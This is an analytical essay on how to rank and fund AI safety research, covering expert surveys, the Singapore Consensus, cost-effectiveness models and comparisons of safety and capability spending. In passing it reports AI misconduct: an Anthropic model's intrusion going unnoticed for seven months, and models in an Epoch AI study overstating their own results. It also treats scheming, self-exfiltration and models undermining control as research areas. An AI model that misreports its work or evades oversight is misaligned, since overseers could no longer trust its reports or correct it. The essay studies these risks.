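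O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, set out to rank the whole field of technical research on AI reliability and security. They divided it into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers, mostly people who had published in those areas. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 of them responded. Respondents chose the categories they knew about and rated their agreement with two statements about each area, on a scale from 1 to 5:

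- **Importance:** solving the area's main problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI (more than 100 deaths or over $10 billion in economic damage).
- **Tractability:** an extra $10 million over the next two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

The two averages multiplied together give a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25. These areas came top:

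| Research area | Importance (number of ratings) | Tractability (number of ratings) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
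| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Tests of cyber capabilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

Nine of the top 15 areas concern evaluation, detection or monitoring. Every area on interactions between several agents ranked in the top 30, while the mathematical theory of deep learning ranked near the bottom.

Respondents also considered some areas important but too large for $10 million and two years. O'Brien and colleagues count eight of these in their summary:

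| Research area | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|
| Access control and secure interfaces to model weights | 4.75 | 2.75 |
| Supply-chain integrity and secure development | 4.57 | 3.00 |
| How language models reason, and the limits of their reasoning | 5.00 | 3.50 |
| Preventing models from copying themselves out of the developer's systems | 4.00 | 2.75 |
| Security of model weights and encryption keys | 4.50 | 3.25 |
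| Confidential computing, which protects data while a chip processes it | 4.57 | 3.43 |
| Detecting modified models or poisoned training data | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| Getting models to reveal what they know | 4.25 | 3.25 |

Their full table adds a ninth, training AI systems with help from weaker ones, which has the smallest gap between the two ratings.

These areas rank low partly because of how the survey defined tractability. Access control ranked 44th with a score of 13.1. If the question had specified $100 million in funding and respondents had then rated access control's tractability at 4.25, it would have tied for third. A small foundation can reasonably use the ranking as it stands, but a government with a larger budget should start from the importance ratings and estimate what each area would cost.

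### How much the ranking can support

First place rests on three importance ratings, all of them 5. If one of those three people had chosen 3 instead, the average would have been 4.33 and the score

$$4.33 \times 4.25 \approx 18.4,$$

which is below fifth place. The two highest scores and the three lowest all come from areas with only three or four ratings of each kind. That is what we would expect if chance had a large influence, because an average of a few ratings lands at the extremes more easily than an average of many.

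More ratings make an area's score more certain, but not enough to establish the order of the areas. Agent oversight had nine ratings of each kind, and respondents agreed about it more than about most areas. If we treat those nine people as a random sample of experts, the 95% interval for its score still runs from about 16 to 23, which covers the scores of all the top 18 areas. The general preference for evaluation and monitoring is more reliable than any single area's rank, because it appears across many areas with different raters.

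Respondents chose which categories to rate, and many probably chose their own field, so the raters were not a random sample. All but one of the 53 respondents gave some area at least a 4 on both questions. O'Brien and colleagues read this as broad optimism, but people seldom rate a problem they have worked on for years as unimportant or hopeless. Because the survey was anonymous, nobody can check how much respondents favoured their own work.

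The researchers dropped 29 areas that had too few ratings, including auditing mechanisms and evaluations of automated AI research, which matter especially for control standards. Their absence from the ranking is not evidence that they matter less. The survey also closed long before the 2026 incidents. Respondents ranked monitoring, threat detection and incident response 33rd, but might have ranked it higher had they known that an intrusion by one of Anthropic's models would go unnoticed for seven months.

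The recommendations don't always follow from the scores either. O'Brien and colleagues advise funders to support "scalable oversight tools" within two years, citing high promise and strong consensus, but the areas in their scalable oversight category ranked between 32nd (debate) and 69th. The recommendation makes more sense if the phrase refers to tools for monitoring agents, which ranked near the top.

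### The 2026 Singapore Consensus

A much larger group worked towards an agreed text instead of a ranking. On 18 and 19 May 2026, more than 100 people from 13 countries met in Singapore for the second International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety. They included researchers from universities and government institutes, and staff of US and Chinese developers such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in July, draws on the *International AI Safety Report* and other recent agendas. It was revised over several rounds of comments from participants and a 14-member steering committee.

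It divides technical safety research into four areas:

- **Risk assessment:** finding out how likely and how severe the possible harms are.
- **Development:** specifying how a system should behave, building it, and verifying that it meets the specification.
- **Control:** monitoring systems after development and intervening when necessary, which is narrower than control in the broad sense.
- **Societal resilience:** preparing society for the failures and misuse that prevention doesn't stop.

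The first edition, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), had only the first three areas. The contributors later made resilience a separate area because the growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. They also added a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents. Its ten principles include human oversight and the ability to interrupt an agent.

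For loss of control, the contributors want better evaluations of models that can tell when they are being tested, with secure access for outside evaluators. They also call for research on models' ability and tendency to undermine control, and for red lines precise enough to apply in practice. Several of their other priorities address the newer problem of developers using AI to oversee AI. Researchers would need ways to verify that the overseeing systems are trustworthy, and to keep models' written reasoning honest and readable. AI systems that only make predictions could serve as guardrails for agents that act. The contributors also want measures of how far companies have automated their own research, and secure ways for authorities to learn about powerful models those companies use internally.

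### What agreement on a text can show

The text is good evidence that no large group of the contributors considers these topics a waste of time. This evidence can help a government defend its funding against the charge that one company or school of thought chose the topics, especially when the contributors include competitors and people from rival countries.

The report doesn't rank its priorities, and its contributors acknowledge that they don't all agree on a ranking. A government that can afford only a tenth of the work therefore gets little help from it in choosing what to fund first. Negotiated texts also tend to grow, because adding someone's topic is easier than persuading them to give it up. The lists in this one cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, child safety, mental health, agents and openly released models as well as loss of control.

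The organisers could fix much of this at the next meeting by giving each contributor 100 points to divide among the priorities and publishing the full distribution, since averages alone would hide disagreement. Respondents to O'Brien and colleagues' survey gave AI architectures designed for verification an average importance of 3.92, but they disagreed more about that area than any other. Some of the 12 raters evidently considered it essential and others nearly useless, and a funder should hear both arguments before deciding.

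Agreement between the agendas is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they share sources and people. The Singapore Consensus draws partly on earlier agendas. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research helped with O'Brien and colleagues' survey and coauthored a later ranking by the research institute RAND and the security company Irregular. Two of his coauthors on that ranking also wrote an agenda on agent security for Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy.

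### RAND and Irregular's ranking

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, describe the RAND and Irregular ranking. It covers AI security, which overlaps with control where it deals with agents' permissions or with models that attack the computers they run on. Fourteen experts at a workshop rated the importance of candidate projects, and seven others estimated the effort each would take. Researchers then counted existing efforts and calculated

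$$\text{cost-effectiveness} = \frac{\text{importance}}{\text{effort} \times (\text{existing efforts} + 1)}.$$

The two resulting rankings look very different. A national strategy to deter attacks on AI companies came first for importance, and an online hub of security resources came first for cost-effectiveness. Formal verification of security properties came ninth for importance, scoring 35.2 to the hub's 8.75, but it scored only 0.03 for cost-effectiveness, compared with the hub's 2.29. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that many of the most important priorities are also among the hardest to carry out.

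These scores depend heavily on how they were calculated. The researchers converted the ratings of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so the step from 4 to 5 adds 90 points. If all 14 experts rated a project and one raised their rating from 4 to 5, the project's average would rise by 6.4 points, nearly half the gap between first and tenth place. The formula also assumes that efforts in the same area share a fixed amount of value. That is reasonable for resource hubs, since a second hub adds little to the first, but it is a poor assumption for research in which one group's results make the next group's work possible.

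Methods for auditing AI companies and systems ranked high for both cost-effectiveness (second) and importance (seventh). This partly fills the gap left by O'Brien and colleagues, who had too few ratings to rank auditing. However, Irregular, which sells audits, helped design the study. Gekker and colleagues disclose this and say that RAND's independent reviewers knew about it when they checked the work. The result is plausible because auditors often complain that they lack a standard, but it would be more convincing from a panel with no commercial connection to the organisers.

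### Theory or evaluation

The agendas of Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AISI put more weight on understanding than RAND and Irregular's agenda, which consists mostly of engineering, shared procedures and policy. Schmidt Sciences' programme on trustworthy AI covers why training leaves models with goals that fail under pressure, how to find measurements that predict behaviour in use, and how to oversee systems that people can't check directly. AISI's Alignment Project invited work in complexity theory, game theory and learning theory, as well as more practical subjects such as interpretability and evaluation.

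All three bodies want better measurements and worry about groups of interacting agents. They disagree about how much to spend on theory that may not help for years. The case for theory is that evaluation works only while people can judge the results. If future models can do work that no person can check, or can recognise every test, more tests won't help, and developers will need training methods they can trust for other reasons. The case for evaluation is that developers are releasing models now, and the theory hasn't yet produced anything an auditor can check.

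The surveys seem to favour evaluation, but they can't settle which research should come first. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their two-year limit puts long-term research at a disadvantage. Their respondents ranked formal verification of AI systems 54th, with a tractability score of 3.09, but they did so before AI had made proofs about ordinary software much easier to produce. Gekker and colleagues' effort estimates also predate Anthropic's October 2026 report on such proofs. A panel asked today might well consider narrow proofs about gateways and stop mechanisms more tractable. It would have less reason to give a higher rating to proofs that a model itself is harmless, because the obstacle there is specifying what counts as harmless.

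Theory and evaluation also have different uses, so a single ranking of the two is not very informative. A funder who wants a better standard by 2028 should mostly pay for evaluation. A funder worried about models that no one can test should pay for theory now, even if it is unlikely to succeed, because starting later would leave less time for the research.

### Ranking research by the decisions it would improve

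Another approach is to ask which decision a piece of research would change, and how much better the decision would be. The following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is unsafe. Releasing an unsafe model would cost society 100 units, releasing a safe one would bring a gain of 5, and holding the model back is worth 0. Without a test, the expected value of release is

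$$0.9 \times 5 - 0.1 \times 100 = -5.5,$$

so the developer should hold the model back.

Now suppose researchers offer a test that clears 90% of safe models and catches a share $c$ of unsafe ones. If the developer releases the model only when the test clears it, the expected value is

$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 5 - 0.1 \times (1-c) \times 100 = 4.05 - 10(1-c).$$

This is positive only when $c$ is above 59.5%. Below that, the developer does better by ignoring the test and holding the model back, so the test has no value.

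| Share of unsafe models caught | Value of releasing only cleared models | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.95 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 75% | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| 90% | 3.05 | 3.05 |

A project that raises the detection rate from zero to 50% has made measurable progress and would deserve a high tractability score. But that progress has no value for this decision, and nearly all the value comes from the work after it. A funder who spreads money across many tests and gets each one halfway could end up with many publications and no test that should change a release decision. It may be better to fund fewer tests until they are good enough to use.

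Half-finished tests can be valuable together. Suppose two tests each catch 50% of unsafe models and clear 90% of safe ones, and their errors are independent. If the developer requires a model to pass both, they catch 75% of unsafe models and clear 81% of safe ones, which is worth about 1.1. If both tests miss the same unsafe models, the second catches no additional ones. Funders, like people who write safety cases, therefore have reason to prefer different kinds of evidence.

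The calculation also shows the value of knowing how good a test is. Suppose the test's detection rate is equally likely to be 40% or 90%. The average is 65%, so relying on the test is worth 0.55. If an auditing exercise could reveal the true rate first, the developer would use the test only if the rate was 90%. That would be worth 3.05 half the time and 0 otherwise, or about 1.5 on average. This is nearly three times the value of relying on the same test without knowing its detection rate.

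The same test can be worth much more or less to another developer. If the chance that the model is unsafe were 3%, releasing it without a test would be worth 1.85, so the developer would release it. A test would then help only if it caught more than about 16% of unsafe models. The main weakness of this approach is that nobody knows the chance or the losses well. But an expert who rates a test's importance at 5 out of 5 has to guess at both, and writing the guesses down lets other people challenge them.

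### Time and prerequisites

A short project can be the better one to start first even when a longer one is more valuable. If there is a 20% chance each year that developers face a critical release decision, a one-year project has an 80% chance of finishing before that decision, and a five-year project has a 33% chance. The longer project would have to be about 2.4 times as valuable to be an equally good choice. If a funder wants both but can run only one at a time, starting with the short project lowers the long one's chance from 33% to 26%, while starting with the long one lowers the short one's chance from 80% to 26%. The short project should go first unless the long one is more than about eight times as valuable.

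Prerequisites also affect the order. Setting a minimum detection rate for auditors requires, in order, models with planted faults, exercises that measure how many of those faults auditors find, and evidence on whether the results apply to natural faults. A threshold set before this work would be a guess. Much of the work requires outside access to models, so that access may deserve early funding even though it produces no findings by itself.

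If developers don't record detection delays or near misses this year, no one can recover them later, and a failure rate calculated in 2028 will be based on less data. Starting these records costs little and requires no scientific breakthrough, so it is one of the strongest candidates for what to do first. By contrast, AI may soon do some research much more cheaply than people can, which is partly why ARIA cancelled a large machine-learning grant. Funders could postpone that work and spend sooner on things AI can't speed up as easily, such as agreement on specifications and long periods of observation.

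### Whether to wait for the science

People who agree on the research may still disagree about what developers should do before it is finished. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who both later served on the steering committee in Singapore.

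The condition is clearly unmet. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* records agreement about what to study, and its contributors say that established evaluation methods can't give high-confidence assurances about a model's worst behaviour. A common objection is that nobody can prove a system safe before building it, so the ban would be permanent. Supporters can reply that developers could still build and study weaker systems, and that failure to meet the condition would be a good reason not to go ahead. The statement also doesn't define scientific consensus, which is a harder problem. Somebody would have to decide which scientists count, how many must agree, and what evidence they need.

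Others prefer provisional standards that regulators revise as evidence comes in. Stephen Casper, a lead writer of the Singapore text, and colleagues argued in 2025 that demanding strong evidence before regulating can leave risks neglected. They therefore wanted early rules to help produce the evidence, for example by requiring developers to document their systems and report incidents. A provisional approach seems right for reporting rules, which are useful even if crude. It is riskier for release thresholds, because companies may treat a provisional number as proof of safety, and regulators may find it hard to tighten later. An expiry date on each threshold would reduce that danger.

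Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan put more weight on society's ability to cope. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI is transformative and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly, but they expect its effects to depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They call for institutional reform and describe societal resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience also depends less on immature science. For example, a hospital can keep backups and rehearse working without its AI systems before anyone knows how to test those systems properly.

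The release example helps explain why these positions differ. Without a test, the developer should hold the model back if the harm from an unsafe release would be 100, but release it if the harm would be below 45. Resilience that cut the harm from 100 to 40 would therefore change the decision even without progress in the science of testing. Such a reduction may be realistic for failures that people can notice and repair. But supporters of a ban mainly worry about an irreversible loss of control, and backups and rehearsals would do little to reduce that harm. For them, only a much lower chance of failure would justify going ahead, and current tests are not good enough to show that the chance is that low.

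## Spending on this research compared with spending on capabilities

How soon developers can show that a model is unlikely to fail depends partly on research funding. Donors and governments sharply increased this funding in 2025 and 2026, but AI companies also increased their own spending, which was already much higher.

### Money for safety research

The largest donor is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), whose main backers are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone and expects to pass $1 billion for the year. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, the theory nonprofit, which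 gets $52 million of that only if its hiring goes well and it needs the computing power.

Some announcements suggest more research funding than they provide. In October 2026 the UK government set out about £600 million of AI funding, of which AISI will receive £120 million. The rest includes money for a laboratory for detecting biological threats, cyber defences, a robotics fund and a chip design academy, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). AISI also has to test new models before release, so not all of its share will pay for research. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that Nvidia's $250 million for UK researchers is computing capacity rather than grants.

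Smaller sums often come from several funders at once. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters of the research nonprofit. The Alignment Project, which AISI launched in July 2025 with over £15 million, has grown to £27 million and made its first 60 grants. The total includes £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* describes a fund for research on interacting agents, with grants of up to $300,000 or $1 million. The $10 million could pay for only ten grants of $1 million.

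| Giver | Recipient | Amount | Period | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Resolution | $160 million ($52 million conditional) | Unspecified | Cash |
| Coefficient Giving | Redwood Research | Over $70 million (recommended) | Two years | Cash |
| Coefficient Giving | Epoch AI | $68 million (recommended) | Three years | Cash |
| UK government | AISI | £120 million ($161 million) | Unspecified | Cash |
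| ARIA | Safeguarded AI programme | £59 million ($79 million) | Mid-2024 to late 2027 | Cash |
| AISI and partners | Alignment Project | £27 million ($36 million) | From July 2025 | Mainly grants |
| Nvidia | UK researchers | $250 million | Five years | Computing |
| Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and others | FAR.AI | Over $30 million | Committed in 2025 | Cash |
| Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, ARIA and others | Researchers on interacting agents | Up to $10 million | 2026 call | Cash |

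Adding up the rows would be misleading because they cover different periods and leave out many grants. Totals by funder are more useful. The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates what each of 11 private funders gave in 2025 and expects to give in 2026. With Coefficient Giving's own figure in place of the bulletin's estimate, the totals are about $0.5 billion for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion or so for 2026.

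The 2026 total is uncertain. It includes $350 million from Longview Philanthropy, extrapolated from half a year, and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a guess based on the foundation's plan to give $1 billion to all its causes. Funders also make some grants through each other, and the total includes these grants twice. Much of the money goes to policy work, training programmes and other activities that don't produce evidence for a control standard.

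Governments outside the UK seem to spend much less. In 2024 the US Congress provided up to $10 million to set up the institute that later became CAISI. In 2025 the European Commission offered contracts worth about €9 million for technical help assessing general-purpose models, including their loss-of-control risks. China's network of safety institutions, the China AI Safety and Development Association, has not published a budget. These figures leave out ordinary research grants, such as those the US National Science Foundation makes for work on trustworthy AI, so they understate what governments spend.

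### Money for capabilities

Anthropic's application to sell shares to the public, filed on 26 October 2026, gives the most detailed recent view of a frontier developer's costs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), the company had revenue of $16.286 billion and an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of the year, so it spent about $17 billion. Computing and infrastructure accounted for $8.945 billion of that, up from $2.334 billion in the same period of 2025. Most of the $80.7 billion net loss came from revaluing financial instruments, which accounted for $72.4 billion, rather than from spending.

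A fair comparison has to separate research from the cost of serving users, but the $8.945 billion figure for computing and infrastructure doesn't split the two. *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (Epoch AI, 2025) estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, of which about $5 billion went to research and training and most of the rest to serving users. Anthropic's research share could be quite different because its revenue has grown so fast. If that share is between 30% and 70%, Anthropic was spending $5 billion to $13 billion a year on research computing in early 2026.

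The large technology companies spend much more, but it is less clear how much of it goes to AI research. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent roughly $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, mostly on data centres and the chips in them, but those data centres also run ordinary websites and serve AI users. Alphabet reported $49 billion of research and development in 2024 and Meta $44 billion, but these totals include work on phones, headsets and advertising.

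Nvidia's sales show how much the whole industry is buying. Its revenue reached $115.8 billion in one quarter, about 93% of it from data centres, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026). This revenue can't be added to the other figures either, because when Microsoft buys chips and rents them to an AI developer, the same chips appear in Nvidia's revenue, Microsoft's capital spending and the developer's computing costs.

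Commitments to future spending are even larger. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. That is about 800 times Coefficient Giving's $1 billion in grants, but the commitments cover many years and the grants cover only one.

### How far the ratio moves

Ratios from about 100 to 1 up to 10,000 to 1 circulate in discussions of AI safety. The figures above can produce that whole range, depending on what goes into each side:

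| What the ratio compares | Capabilities | Safety | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research computing inside Anthropic, one week in July 2026 | 94% | 6% | 16 to 1 |
| OpenAI's research computing and Coefficient Giving's commitments, 2024 | $5 billion | $168 million | 30 to 1 |
| Nvidia's revenue at its latest yearly rate and private safety giving expected in 2026 | $463 billion | $1.8 billion | 260 to 1 |
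| Capital spending by four technology companies and private safety giving, 2025 | $400 billion | $0.5 billion | 800 to 1 |
| Nvidia's revenue at its latest yearly rate and the whole Alignment Project | $463 billion | $36 million | 13,000 to 1 |

The ratio of 13,000 to 1 is arithmetically correct but useless, because it compares an industry's main supplier with one grant programme. The ratios of 260 to 1 and 800 to 1 are only a little better, because they include the cost of serving users in capability spending and exclude all the safety research that AI companies pay for themselves.

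The 16 to 1 ratio comes from Anthropic's estimate for 13 to 20 July, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). It counts all other research computing as capability work. One week may not be typical. If a large training run doubled the company's total computing while safety researchers' use stayed the same, their share would fall from 6% to 3%. Computing is also only part of the cost, and safety research may use more staff time for each dollar of computing than capability research does.

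Even so, the 6% makes a large difference to any estimate for the whole field. Let $R$ be what all developers spend on research, $s$ the share that goes to safety, and $G$ the money from outside. The ratio is then

$$\frac{(1-s)R}{sR + G}.$$

Suppose $G$ is $1.8 billion and $R$ is $100 billion. If every developer spent 6% on safety, the ratio of capabilities spending to safety spending would be about 12 to 1. At 1% it would be 35 to 1, and at zero 56 to 1. If $R$ were only $50 billion, the same three shares would give 10, 22 and 28 to 1. So the ratio is probably in the tens when only research is counted. That is still a large imbalance, but a ratio of thousands to one requires counting data centres as capabilities spending and only a few grants as safety spending.

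The most important unknown here is $s$, and each company could calculate its own share. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they divide their computing, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor its figures. A standard could require every developer to report an annual figure that covers staff as well as computing.

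### What counts as safety research

A developer that reports its safety share also has to decide what to include, and much of the work serves both safety and capabilities. Safety researchers did much to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and it also helped turn language models into popular products. FAR.AI cites it as an example of how transformative safety research can be. Training an agent not to cheat on its tests also serves both purposes, since customers will pay more for an agent whose work they can trust.

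The choice of what counts as safety can change the ratio more than a large grant would. Suppose half of Anthropic's 6% is work it would have done anyway to improve its products. If that half is not counted as safety, the ratio rises from 16 to 1 to 32 to 1. Suppose instead that ten percentage points of the other 94% go to making agents more reliable. If that work is counted as safety, the ratio falls to about 5 to 1. A company that wants to look responsible will tend to choose the broader definition.

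The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's legal purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI", which covers both kinds of work and so doesn't help to separate them. A workable test might be whether the company would have paid for a project if it had no effect on sales or on the abilities of the next model. Applying this test would take judgement, so an auditor should see a list of the projects and not only a percentage. Projects that serve both purposes could be listed separately, so that readers could calculate the ratio with them counted on either side.

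Donated computing can reasonably be valued at its market price, its cost to the donor, or its worth to the recipient. Suppose a cloud company donates computing that it usually sells for $50 million and that costs it $25 million to supply, and the researchers who receive it would have been just as happy with $30 million in cash. If the gift is being compared with what companies paid for computing, the market price is the consistent choice, but it overstates the gift's value to researchers who mainly need staff.

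It is also unclear how much of Nvidia's gift will support safety research. *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (Carrillo, 2026) names the British Open-Ended Learning and Discovery Lab among the beneficiaries. Open-ended learning, in which a system keeps finding new things to learn, is at least as much a capability subject as a safety one. Imperial College London, another beneficiary, has not said which projects will use the computing. The gift comes to $50 million a year, slightly less than Nvidia's hourly revenue.

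### The proposal to spend a third

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. It cited an estimate that only 1 to 3% of AI publications were about safety. The estimate excludes companies' unpublished research, but it broadly agrees with the spending ratios, since a 2% share would mean 49 other AI publications for each one on safety.

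If a third of research computing went to safety, the ratio of other research to safety would be 2 to 1. To raise the safety share from 6% to a third within the same total budget, Anthropic would have to multiply its safety computing by about 5.6 and cut its other research computing by 29%. If it instead left capability research unchanged and added money for safety, it would need almost eight times as much safety computing. Suppose half of Anthropic's computing expense goes to research, which would be about $9 billion a year at the early 2026 rate. Raising the safety share to a third within that budget would add about $2.4 billion a year to safety, more than all the private funders in the bulletin expect to give in 2026.

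The proposal is less drastic when budgets are growing quickly. Anthropic's computing expense rose 3.8 times in a year. If its research computing grew by the same factor and a third of the new total went to safety, its capability research would still be 2.7 times as large as before. A developer growing this quickly could therefore adopt the proposal without cutting capability research. It would still fall behind a competitor that grew as fast and spent 6% on safety, which is a reason to apply the rule to every developer at once.

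The main objection is that a ratio measures neither need nor usefulness. If chip prices double, capability research costs more and the ratio gets worse, even though the science of control hasn't changed. A company could also meet the target by relabelling projects or by funding research that no standard will ever use.

It would be better to estimate the need directly, though any estimate is very uncertain. Showing that an agent's failure rate is below one in a million would cost about $300,000 at ten cents a trial, or $30 million at $10 a trial. Suppose a standard covers ten such properties, and five developers each release four models a year. The resulting 200 rounds of testing would cost $60 million a year at the lower price, which donors could already pay, or $6 billion at the higher price, which is more than three times what private funders expect to give to the whole field in 2026. Research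 that made long agent tests cheaper could therefore be worth more than a large increase in the testing budget.

This uncertainty is also the best argument for a fixed share. Nobody can yet properly estimate what the research would cost, and without a rule, a developer spends only as much on safety as its managers can defend against commercial demands. A share also grows with the capability research that creates the need for testing. But one third isn't based on a calculation like the one behind aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. It makes sense as a rough way of saying that safety should get several times its present share. It would be a weak requirement in a control standard, because a developer could meet it and still know little about its model. It would be better to require specific measurements, such as monitors' detection rates, and let developers spend whatever is needed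 to produce them.

### Whether more money would buy more science

Money helps only if funders can find people to do the research. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety. FAR.AI's $30 million is for an organisation growing from 15 researchers to more than 30, which suggests a cost of up to about $1 million per researcher. That money also pays for events and fellowships, however, and may last more than a year. At $1 million each, Coefficient Giving's $1 billion for 2026 would pay for 1,000 researchers, well above McAleese's estimate of 600.

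An essay in the blog The Counterfactual concludes that the field can't absorb billions of dollars for research and should spend them on media campaigns and political work. It has a point about speed, since a pool of trained researchers that grows by 25% a year takes about three years to double. But the essay also lists ways to raise this limit, including hiring senior researchers away from capability work at $500,000 to $1 million a year. Resolution already pays well above nonprofit and academic salaries, though it won't match the shares that AI companies give their staff. Higher pay adds to safety research and takes away from capability research when someone switches fields because of it, but it may look wasteful if it only raises salaries within the safety field.

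A simple model shows what happens when money grows faster than people. Suppose the amount of useful research depends equally on researchers $L$ and computing $K$:

$$Y = \sqrt{LK}.$$

If donors triple both the computing and the number of researchers, research triples. If they triple the computing but can find only 25% more researchers, research rises by a factor of $\sqrt{1.25 \times 3}$, or about 1.9. This formula weights the two equally, but nobody has measured how they combine in this field, and a study that trains dozens of models needs more computing than one that reviews incident reports. Even so, a large increase in funding will probably produce a smaller increase in results over the first few years.

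Grantmakers are also in short supply. The Counterfactual's essay counts 30 to 60 in the field and reports that three people at Coefficient Giving handled $140 million of technical grants in 2025. At that rate, $1 billion would take about 21 people. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its doing more, and has cut the number of people who must approve a typical grant to two. Within 12 days of the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety. Speed is valuable when a field has a few years to prepare, and a bad grant is usually a smaller loss than a late one. But less scrutiny before a grant makes it more important to check the results afterwards, and the field also has few people to do that.

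Outside researchers can't simply buy some kinds of access, such as access to the saved versions of o3 that OpenAI let some of them retrain. A law or an agreement could provide such access at little cost. Companies already have it for their own models, so a dollar spent inside a company may produce more evidence than a dollar spent outside, but the company can choose what to study and publish. This is another reason to judge funding by the checks it makes possible, since $10 million with deep access to a model could be worth more than $50 million without it.

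According to The Counterfactual's essay, the OpenAI Foundation holds $180 billion of shares in OpenAI, and Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. If this money arrives, much of the research on whether AI companies' products are safe will depend on the value of those companies. An auditor whose largest donor would lose billions from a bad report has a conflict of interest, even if the donor never interferes. The money could also shrink quickly. EconoTimes, citing Reuters, reports that shares in three companies that rent out AI computing fell by more than 30% in October 2026. Public funding would avoid the conflict of interest, and multi-year grants paid in advance would reduce the risk of a sudden loss of funding.

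### AI as a source of research labour

If AI systems could do the research, the shortage of people would matter much less. Anthropic estimates in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Most of this work has a clear target, such as making a program faster or raising a score.

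AI does much worse when it has to come up with the idea. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars of experiments. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence of AI's ability to invent.

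Peter Kirgis and colleagues had found something similar in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. One training method and two questions are a small sample, and the models tested are already about a generation old. Still, both studies suggest that AI is better at carrying out experiments than at deciding which experiment would answer a question.

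The models in Epoch AI's study also overstated their results when they wrote them up. This is a more serious problem in control research than in capability research. Someone can test a new capability method by running it, but control research often produces claims that are harder to check, such as "the monitor catches 90% of sabotage attempts". An AI that exaggerates would make a weak safeguard look strong, and researchers would have to repeat much of its work to discover the error.

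Suppose a study takes ten weeks, six for engineering and four for designing the comparison and judging the results. An AI that did the engineering instantly would make the study 2.5 times as fast. If the researchers then spent two weeks checking the AI's work, the study would be about 1.7 times as fast. Capability researchers who can score their results automatically may need to do much less checking, so AI could speed up their work more and widen the gap between the two fields even if the spending ratio stayed the same.

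Resolution expects AI to help theoretical work like its own more than this suggests, on the grounds that theorists have better ways to check whether they are right than researchers who try to raise a score. That is true of proofs, which a computer can check, but much less true of deciding whether a theorem's assumptions fit a real model. Parts of the empirical research can also be checked reliably. For example, an AI could write thousands of fake incidents for testing monitors, though researchers would still have to judge a sample of them for realism.

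The more research AI does, the more a group's output will depend on its computing budget, and outside researchers have much smaller budgets. If 30% to 70% of Anthropic's computing expense was for research and 6% of that went to safety, the company was spending roughly $320 million to $750 million a year on safety computing in early 2026. That is 6 to 15 times what Nvidia's gift provides each year to all its UK recipients.
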